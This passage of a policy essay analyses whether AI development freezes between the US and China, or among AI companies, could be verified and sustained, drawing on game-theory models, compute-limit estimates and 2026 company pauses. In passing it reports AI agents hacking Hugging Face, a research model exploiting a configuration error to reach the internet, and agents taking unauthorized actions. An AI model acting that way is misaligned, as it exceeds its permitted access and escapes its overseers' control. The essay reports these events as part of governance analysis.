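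A freeze on AI could work the same way, with a limited period of open deployment after a suspected breach and then a return to the limit. The table applies this to the earlier example with t = 5, assuming the race starts in the period after the alarm.

| Length of the race after an alarm | Chance of discovery needed, no false alarms | Chance needed, 2% false alarms | Value of the freeze to each side, 2% false alarms |
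|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 27% | 31% | 28.6 |
| 10 periods | 17% | 21% | 27.9 |
| For ever | 11% | 15% | 26.9 |

If the parties punish suspected cheating by resuming the race for a limited time, a shorter race wastes less after a false alarm, so the freeze is worth more. But a shorter race also deters cheating less, so the chance of detection has to be higher. More lenient penalties therefore require better monitoring, which brings back the need for inspectors.

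The economist David Pearce, in a 1992 passage quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), explains that making up for a milder punishment by reacting to weaker evidence usually loses efficiency, because weaker evidence is worse at telling good behaviour from bad. For rivals in a freeze, it is generally better to ignore weak hints and respond firmly to strong evidence than to answer every rumour with a small retaliation, though governments tend to find this hard.

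Green and Porter's theory applies only partly to AI. It assumes a stable industry, which AI is not. A temptation of 5 this year could be 12 next year if models become more useful for research, and a freeze that held at first would then fail even though neither side's intentions had changed. The theory also assumes that everyone sees the same public signal, so all the firms know when a punishment begins and ends. But suspicion of a secret AI project might come from intelligence that only one side has. If Washington resumed deployment because of a report it couldn't show Beijing, Beijing would see an unprovoked breach, and Washington would take Beijing's response as confirmation of its suspicion.

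They also show that, under imperfect information, the best cartel often holds back less output than a monopolist would, giving up some profit in normal times to make punishments rarer and shorter. A looser freeze might likewise survive where a strict one would not, because it leaves less to gain by cheating.

### Unequal rivals and fixed end dates

The simple model treats the two sides as identical, but the United States and China are not. A side that expects to win a race has less reason to fear one. If its payoff from racing is 2.5 instead of 1, the chance of discovery it must face for the freeze to hold rises from 11% to 44%. Both sides have to meet this condition, so the freeze depends on the incentives of the side that wants it less. If one side prefers a race outright, reciprocity can't hold the freeze, because the threat of a race won't deter that side. Having several companies on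 each side makes a freeze even harder to hold, since any of them could start the race and the rival might not know which one to blame.

A fixed end date is another weakness. In the last month of a six-month freeze, a side that cheats doesn't risk losing its rival's future restraint, because the freeze is about to end anyway. If both sides expect cheating in the sixth month, they have no future restraint to protect in the fifth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. In practice cooperation probably breaks down less completely, because rivals who expect to make further agreements still have a reason to comply. But the problem is a reason to prefer freezes that last until some condition is met over freezes that expire on a known date.

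The threat also has to be believable. After a discovered breach, both sides would be better off restoring the freeze than racing forever, so a cheater who expects quick forgiveness has little to fear. In Green and Porter's model, firms carry out the punishment because they understand that restraint depends on it. It is harder to predict whether a president or a chief executive would reason the same way.

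### When knowing more about a rival adds to the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that more information about a rival can do harm. Their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the two teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

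Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team's skill is public. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's skill is a random number between zero and the maximum shown, so when the maximum is higher, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

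| Enmity | Maximum skill | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | All skill public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When all skill is public, the leading team's precautions depend on how close the race is. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead takes only a fifth of the full precautions, because if it took more, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Teams that know only their own skill take risks when they are weak, and the winner usually isn't weak. Teams that don't know any team's skill, even their own, can't tell when a risk would help them win, and they behave most safely. Public information is still safer than private information in the second row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

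This result depends on several strong assumptions, namely that the race happens once and has a single winner, that precautions always slow a team down, and that the teams can't make agreements. The safest case, in which teams don't know their own capabilities, also doesn't apply to today's developers, who test their own models constantly. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams were in effect in this position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

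The most important limit is that the information in the paper's model concerns how capable a rival is, while an inspector checks whether a rival is keeping a promise. So the paper doesn't show that independent verification would be dangerous. It does give a reason to design checks that confirm compliance but reveal as little as possible about how capable the hidden AI models are, since a party that learned its rival was only just behind might be tempted to break the freeze. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

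### A leader that slows down alone

Another argument from self-interest doesn't depend on reciprocity. A leader that is far enough ahead can hold back regardless of what its rival does, and if it isn't relying on the rival's promise, it has nothing to verify. *America First*, a newsletter post written after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, suggested that slowing public US models might slow everyone, since Chinese developers learn from them. Its author admitted that this was speculation.

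ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

Much of this following is distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in US Senate testimony as prompting one AI model for outputs that are used to train another. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts to distill Claude. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind the leader. A developer that trails by a few months can also copy techniques that have worked for others, buy training data after its price has dropped, and take ideas from published research or stolen secrets.

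The figure for the current gap comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability. It found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but US companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

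IFP calculated that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the US developers about 13 months ahead without distillation. IFP then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese developers four times as many chips. That comparison fits the 13-month estimate, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth a little over three months, so quadrupling compute is worth about six and a half.

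That consistency doesn't justify much confidence, because the evidence on distillation is thin. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that distillation reduced the compute needed severalfold on one test and by several orders of magnitude on another. Epoch's weak guess was that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, which is compatible with IFP's figure and with quite a few others. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting's full effect exceeds six and a half months, since distillation is only part of it.

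Even the current gap is in dispute. A joint assessment by the American and British governments, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. But Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The American lead could also grow. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. By the rule of thumb above, losing both would set Chinese developers back almost three more months.

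### Why holding back a release might preserve the lead

If ChinaTalk's figures are roughly right, a freeze on general release hurts the leader less than it seems to. If American developers held every new model for an extra six months, their customers would get older models, but Chinese developers would also be learning from models about six months older. The gap between the best released models on each side might stay much the same, and Chinese developers could fall further behind the best unreleased American model. Epoch AI similarly lists the withholding of top models among the things that would make it harder to keep up through distillation.

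A delay of this kind can hold without any inspector in China, because it doesn't depend on China's compliance. But ChinaTalk says the delay isn't really a slowdown, since capabilities keep growing inside the companies. It helps only with dangers that come from public access, such as criminals using a new model for hacking.

American companies have begun to block distillation by other means. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese developers would lose less from a release delay, because they could copy less from a released model anyway. ChinaTalk doubts that it will last. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a model's actions in coding tasks remain visible even when the company hides the model's reasoning. Coding is also where Chinese developers seem to have copied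 most.

Limits on compute or on automated AI research would slow the leader's actual progress, so they are a harder test. ChinaTalk expects them to reduce the US lead substantially but not eliminate it. If American developers gave up half their compute, the rule of about three months per doubling implies that their advantage from compute would fall from 13 months to about ten. This assumes that the old relationship between compute and capability continues, which it might not once AI does much of the research.

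A complete halt is harder to defend on these figures. The 13 to 14 months apply if China can't follow at all, but a halt would leave the existing American models on sale, and Chinese developers could keep learning from them until they drew level. The usual way of measuring the gap can also mislead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. "Seven months behind" normally means the first, which doesn't show how long a halt would be safe. Passing the leader is harder than catching up, though. Epoch AI argues that copying and distillation mainly help a follower catch up, and that it would need to innovate faster than the leader to overtake.

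The American "leader" in this argument is a group of companies that, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays its releases by six months may stay ahead of China but fall behind an American competitor. The United States can slow down alone only if its companies slow down together, which would require a law or an agreement among them. That freeze would raise the same questions about cheating, although American courts could at least enforce it.

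### The lead as a limit on slowing down

Amodei draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. But he also writes that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

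These claims are in tension. With a lead of seven to nine months, the democracies can't gain a year by themselves, let alone two. Amodei's plan therefore ends with global coordination and the challenge of verifying it, so on his reasoning unilateral restraint is a start and the rest requires China's participation. If Chinese developers fell 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow, the most time the democracies could gain alone would rise to just over a year, at the bottom of the range he hopes for.

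ChinaTalk is more convincing about release delays, because Amodei sets his limit as if China's speed were independent of America's, and it clearly isn't. For a real slowdown in capabilities, his limit is too strict in its details but right in principle. A follower with its own chips and researchers will eventually catch up, and nobody knows the date to within six months.

Politics may make the limit bind much sooner than the data suggest. Qian, a researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, and none of them had a clear answer. Judging by their policies, they wanted the lead to be as large as possible. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". Someone who thinks that way would probably say the same about a lead of 14 months, and would never find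 a good time to use any of it to slow down.

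## The case that a freeze would fail even with inspectors

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is complying, but they can't make either government want a freeze. On 26 September 2026, after a summit that produced a channel for handling AI incidents, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that the United States led China by a year or more, and that a country in the lead doesn't open its work to the other side. Inspection would require that kind of opening, so Trump was rejecting inspection as well as a slowdown.

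International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI Before It Slips Beyond Human* (2026) reported in December that Chinese AI researchers were also pushing back against the American companies' calls to slow down and wanted targeted safeguards instead. Researchers don't speak for the Chinese government, but the science magazine Nautilus notes that the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

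Trump's estimate of the lead is well above the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured, yet he saw the lead as a reason to keep going. This fits Qian's argument that the obstacle is psychological. Even when tests show Chinese models months behind, Americans worry that China's talent, electricity, data or commercial use of AI will turn out to matter more. Qian calls these worries the "but China" bundle and considers most of them irrelevant or ill-informed. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. As for talent, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

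If that is right, better information may not produce restraint, because people who discount test results can discount an inspector's report too. But Qian is writing about how far ahead the United States feels it must be, while an inspector would report whether China has stopped. A politician who fears losing a lead has less to fear if the rival has stopped. The argument is therefore stronger against the United States slowing down alone than against a mutual freeze.

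Leaders can also change their minds, or voters can replace them. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, quotes an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November, and interprets this as a demand for a pause on AI itself. He campaigns for such a pause, however, and many of those voters may have been objecting only to their electricity bills. Still, the unwillingness of leaders in 2026 is a reason to doubt that a freeze will start soon, but weaker evidence about how long one would last if a later government wanted it.

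### A prize too large for any penalty

Sceptics argue that a freeze could fail even if the leaders agreed to it, because whoever first builds superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage that no sanction could outweigh. In the repeated game, a player will cheat if the gain is large enough, even when detection is certain. Superintelligence could make cheating more attractive than it is in the game, since the winner might be strong enough to escape punishment. MIRI, which wants a halt, accepts that a state may rush to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. Other states that doubt they can stop it may then abandon the agreement and race as well.

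The argument depends on the cheater expecting to control what it builds. If MIRI is right that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, cheating would bring no advantage, and a government that believed this would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors. But the government most confident of keeping control has the most reason to cheat, whether or not its confidence is justified. The argument is also weak against a freeze on ordinary product releases, where a cheater would gain some months of sales and attention.

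For the extreme case, MIRI's proposed agreement relies on stopping a forbidden project before it succeeds. It allows escalation from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. Whether this would work depends on how much time a project still needs to succeed when it is discovered, and that time is likely to shrink as a freeze goes on.

### How a limit on computing wears out

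A limit on training compute caps the number of calculations a developer may do, but not the capability the developer gets from them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a fixed limit permits three times as much effective training after one year and nine times as much after two. After one year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

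The parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years to keep it as strict as it was at the start. MIRI points out that the treaty's technical body could change the limit immediately, for 30 days unless the governing council objects. That helps with legal training runs but not with secret ones, which need fewer chips every year and so become harder to find.

How quickly secret training runs become harder to find depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, which nobody knows precisely. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A cheater gains little by matching a model that everyone can already use, so suppose it wants one with ten times Astra's effective training. With 2026 methods, it would need about a million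 chips for the same four to six months. The table shows how that number falls if training becomes three times as efficient each year, with a slower and a faster rate for comparison.

| Time since the freeze began | Chips needed if efficiency doubles yearly | If it triples | If it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 250,000 | 111,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 years | 31,000 | 4,100 | 320 |
| 10 years | 980 | 17 | Less than 1 |

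For the first two years, the cheater would need a site so large that Scher and colleagues would expect inspectors or satellites to find it. After five years, whether they would find it depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, the chips needed after ten years would fit in one server rack, which nobody could count on finding.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Developers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and a freeze that took away the compute for those experiments should slow them down. Banning the research itself, as MIRI's team proposes, might slow them further. But for a freeze to last a decade, methods would have to improve much more slowly, and an inspector who counts chips cannot affect how fast they improve.

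Developers can also raise capability without more training by letting a finished model do more computing on each question, which often gives better answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of producing new capability at the frontier, and a limit on training does not restrict it.

Meanwhile the number of chips keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, with both still installing chips. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but one that cheats at month 24 needs only 5.7 months. The shorter this time is, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Once it drops below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9 in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than at least one country gains from cooperating.

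If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation is never worthwhile. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5. All of these durations fall far short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one of the proposals that prompted the paper. The dates deserve little weight because Gan calls the numbers illustrative and took several from that project's guesses. The mechanism is more convincing, since chips that a country installs legally during a pause would make a later breakout faster, even if inspectors had counted every one.

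Those chips would also be available when the freeze ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that catches up quickly after a pause because it has more compute than before. In its scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the total risk of catastrophe if it comes at the start of the most dangerous period of development, but raises it if it begins after about month 13, because the developer then holds a more dangerous model for the year. A freeze can therefore increase the risk even if it lasts its full term.

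### Countries and companies outside the freeze

A freeze may fail because of countries that never joined, even if every member keeps it. MIRI lists several ways this could happen. An outside country could build superintelligence, host a member's secret research, or hire researchers the freeze has put out of work. It could also keep improving chips and algorithms, so cheaters would need fewer chips. And its companies could undercut competitors who have to pay for compliance, giving those competitors a reason to lobby against joining.

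MIRI's answer is to deny outsiders the chips. American companies design most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of those, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could cut off everyone else, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would get access to shared computing, while non-members would face trade restrictions and perhaps sabotage.

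This is a good answer for most countries, at least for some years, but not if the outsider is the United States or China. MIRI concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks that would take a country with little compute many years.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Five recognised states had the bomb when countries ratified the treaty, and four more have acquired it in the more than fifty years since. The article credits American military protection, more than the treaty, for keeping American allies from building their own. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a model for dealing with a country that defies the agreement, but North Korea still has its weapons. By MIRI's own standard, a single reckless AI project is enough to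 undo everyone else's caution, so four new nuclear states looks like a much worse record than it may to someone who feared dozens.

A company that refuses to join a voluntary freeze could also lead those that joined to loosen their limits. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

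### Removing the ability to train

Most of these objections assume that both sides keep powerful general-purpose chips and rely on inspectors to notice misuse. Some researchers would instead remove the ability to misuse the chips, most crudely by switching them off. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that mutual verification could collapse merely because states think someone might fool the monitoring. As a last resort, states could disconnect their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. That is easy to check, but everyone loses the use of existing AI models.

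An October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposes a "hardwired pause" of about ten years to try to avoid this drawback. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips only for inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a question. The new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, so even a large number of them couldn't practically train a successor to Astra. Holliday told Nautilus that designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards.

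One version fixes a single model's weights permanently in the chip. Such chips already exist on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one from the startup Taalas that contains a small Llama model from Meta. The company says the chip runs the model 74 times as fast as a leading Nvidia chip, though nobody had published independent tests. The chip still has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, so even a hardwired model isn't completely fixed. Chips of this kind make little commercial sense while developers replace their models every few months. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen note in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a pause would remove that drawback.

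Existing chips are a harder problem, because they can still train models. Governments would have to find and register them, check that nobody was using them for training, and phase them out as inference-only chips became available. Fithian expects purchase and tax records to reveal most of the existing chips. His co-author Krueger says governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them.

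The missing 0.1% could still matter. If the world had 10 million such chips, 10,000 would be missing, and at the tripling rate used above, those would be enough for the cheater's model after a little over four years. One cheater would have to control all of them and keep them working, which is unlikely. Even so, a ten-year pause would need either a better census or slower progress in algorithms. The Mint article accepts that hiding a violation could get easier as training becomes more efficient, and it makes the length of the pause depend on this.

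So the plan still needs inspectors. They would have to monitor the old chips for years, using tools that Fithian says are still in development, and monitor the chip factories for as long as the pause lasted. Their job would get easier later on, since a few factories are simpler to monitor than every data centre. The plan would also stop the growth in training-capable chips that shortens the response time in Gan's model. It would not stop people from running existing models for longer on each question, or from using them to look for better training methods.

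The United States and China would both have to agree, and the paper assumes that each wants to pause if it can verify that the other has. Holliday thinks the United States could start alone for a while, which might interest China, but the full ten years would require both countries. Countries that control parts of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Germany, could slow down a superpower that refused, though Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching an agreement. The proposal therefore doesn't solve the problem of leaders who don't want a freeze, and Holliday says political willingness may be the hardest part. He adds that a cyberattack that crippled critical infrastructure might change what policymakers consider reasonable.

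A hardwired pause would also freeze training but not deployment. On the day it began, Anthropic could still release Model 2, or any other model it had finished, and run it on the chips it already owned. Chips that accept only approved models could prevent this later, but only if the approved list excluded Model 2. Governments would have to negotiate that list separately and would need inspectors to enforce it until the old chips were gone.

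## How freezes by AI developers have fared

The hardwired pause is still only a proposal, but since 2023 AI companies have promised to freeze work and some have done so, nearly always without independent verification. In most of these cases, the company itself decided when to end the freeze. The cases therefore show little about how a freeze survives a breach, but a good deal about what companies will give up unilaterally and for how long.

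### The pause letter and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every key developer, and to be imposed by governments if the companies didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer adopted the proposal.

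Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. In May, Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini, and it later claimed that the largest version outperformed GPT-4. So OpenAI may have done roughly what the signatories wanted for some of those six months, though it had promised nothing, while Google did the opposite. Outsiders knew this much only because company executives chose to disclose it.

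Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He thinks studying alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. This was a conditional freeze, but each company set its own thresholds and largely judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The written policies that followed were often narrower than the pledge. Only half of those METR compared set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

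### A pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic had a policy of this kind before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were. The company promised to pause scaling whenever it lacked the safeguards for the next level.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the full definition, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision of October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. By Anthropic's account there was no breach, because it had changed the rule before doing what the old version forbade. A journalist could at least notice the change because Anthropic publishes past versions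 of the policy.

In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, according to the games site Attack of the Fanboy. It now says it will delay development if it thinks it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Semafor likewise reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

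The new condition limits how long a pause can last. Suppose Anthropic leads by three months, finds that its next model is too dangerous to continue developing, and pauses. If a rival catches up three months later, Anthropic may resume because it no longer leads, although its model is as dangerous as before. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the policy can rarely require a pause longer than that.

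A rival's restraint matters under this policy only insofar as it helps Anthropic stay ahead, so the policy isn't quite reciprocal. If every developer adopted it, only the front-runner would ever have to pause, and in a close race perhaps nobody would.

To apply the policy honestly, Anthropic also needs to know whether it leads, but it can only estimate this because it doesn't know OpenAI's or Google's unreleased models. An independent body with access to all three companies could settle the question. It would not have resolved Kaplan's complaint, though, because he was objecting to competitors who raced openly, which can be seen without an inspector.

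### The first holds of 2026

Two months later Anthropic did restrict its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to chosen partners. It set no date for general release, which was to wait for better safeguards. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Anthropic kept the restriction anyway. Of these holds, this one came closest to surviving a known failure, although outsiders rather than Anthropic had broken the limit.

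The Next Web notes in its timeline that Anthropic later released Mythos. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Outsiders could see that Mythos wasn't on public sale but not when it had been ready, so they have to take Amodei's word for how much time Anthropic gave up.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for how well it does a task, but only for the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI said the pause did not halt all research.

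OpenAI announced its two-week freeze after it had ended, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Only OpenAI could judge when it had enough evidence. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

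Another of OpenAI's conditions would have been easier to check. OpenAI said many Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to computing environments that met a new security standard. An auditor with access to the systems could have confirmed whether a particular workload had moved, without judging whether a model was safe. The company planned to move safety work first, so in principle an auditor could also have checked the order.

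Anthropic disclosed a pause two weeks after OpenAI did. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old work. These criteria were a stronger rule than a fixed end date, but Anthropic still decided whether a team had met them.

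OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while teams of AI agents tried to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them, barred internet access for frontier training and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying this was "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which fits OpenAI's count only if the company waited more than two weeks before stopping.

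OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A rival that was holding back because it thought OpenAI was still paused would have been mistaken for about three weeks. OpenAI had made no agreement with anyone, but a reciprocal freeze could hardly work with notice that late. Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reviewed parts of OpenAI's internal system in a pilot and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes.

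OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The release had been planned for October. A month later, the commentator thezvi was already looking ahead to a 6.2 version in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Unless a company specifies which capability it is freezing, it can shelve one numbered model and release a stronger one under the next number without breaking its word.

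### September's endorsements and the releases that followed

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*. He had already said in July that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported.

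Developers kept introducing new frontier models. Tech Trenches gives the dates for Anthropic's models. 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon, but the later Google dates come from a weaker source, *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon announced, with restricted access at first |
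| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Four Gemini 4 models, ending with Gemini 4 Neon |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, and by late October thezvi considered it clearly the best model available. Critics understandably felt that the call had lasted less than two weeks.

But the companies had not agreed to a freeze. Amodei had written that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed only to admitting embedded evaluators. Common limits on the pace of progress were his second step, which he said would need the government's support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Amodei, Altman and Musk separately endorsed the idea of pacing, but none of them named a level of capability, a starting date or anything that a company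 would give up. A company could therefore launch a model and still agree with the idea.

These releases show that agreement in principle among rivals had no visible effect on what Anthropic and Google sold that autumn. They don't show that an unverified freeze fails, because no rule forbade the launches and an inspector would have had no violation to report. Only OpenAI cancelled a launch, and it attributed the cancellation to the model's behaviour.

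### The holds of 30 November

Amodei's second essay described pauses with more definite terms. The first pause delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, and he said no incident had prompted it.

The company used the time to move staff and rebuild its security. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

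The second hold, the 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors, exempts safety, security and alignment work. Amodei calls it an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and that the essay mentions no log of which jobs used the new model. Amodei did suggest that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt. METR's staff may be well placed to do that, but such a check is so far only a possibility.

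Reports differ on how many models the third hold, on general release, covers. Scripps News describes a pause on new advanced models generally. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* says that Anthropic postponed only some models, which had not met its standards for more capable systems, and separately limited internal use of one model during testing. Tech Trenches also describes a hold on some newer models, to last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. The narrower version, which would let Anthropic release another model without breaking its word, is more likely because two reports describe it and give reasons for the hold.

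Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but he also made a larger promise in a parenthesis: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. Without a test that would trigger a stop, the promise is only a statement of intent.

### What a prospectus can prove

Critics asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay had happened. The usual answer is the prospectus, which is part of the S-1, the registration document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

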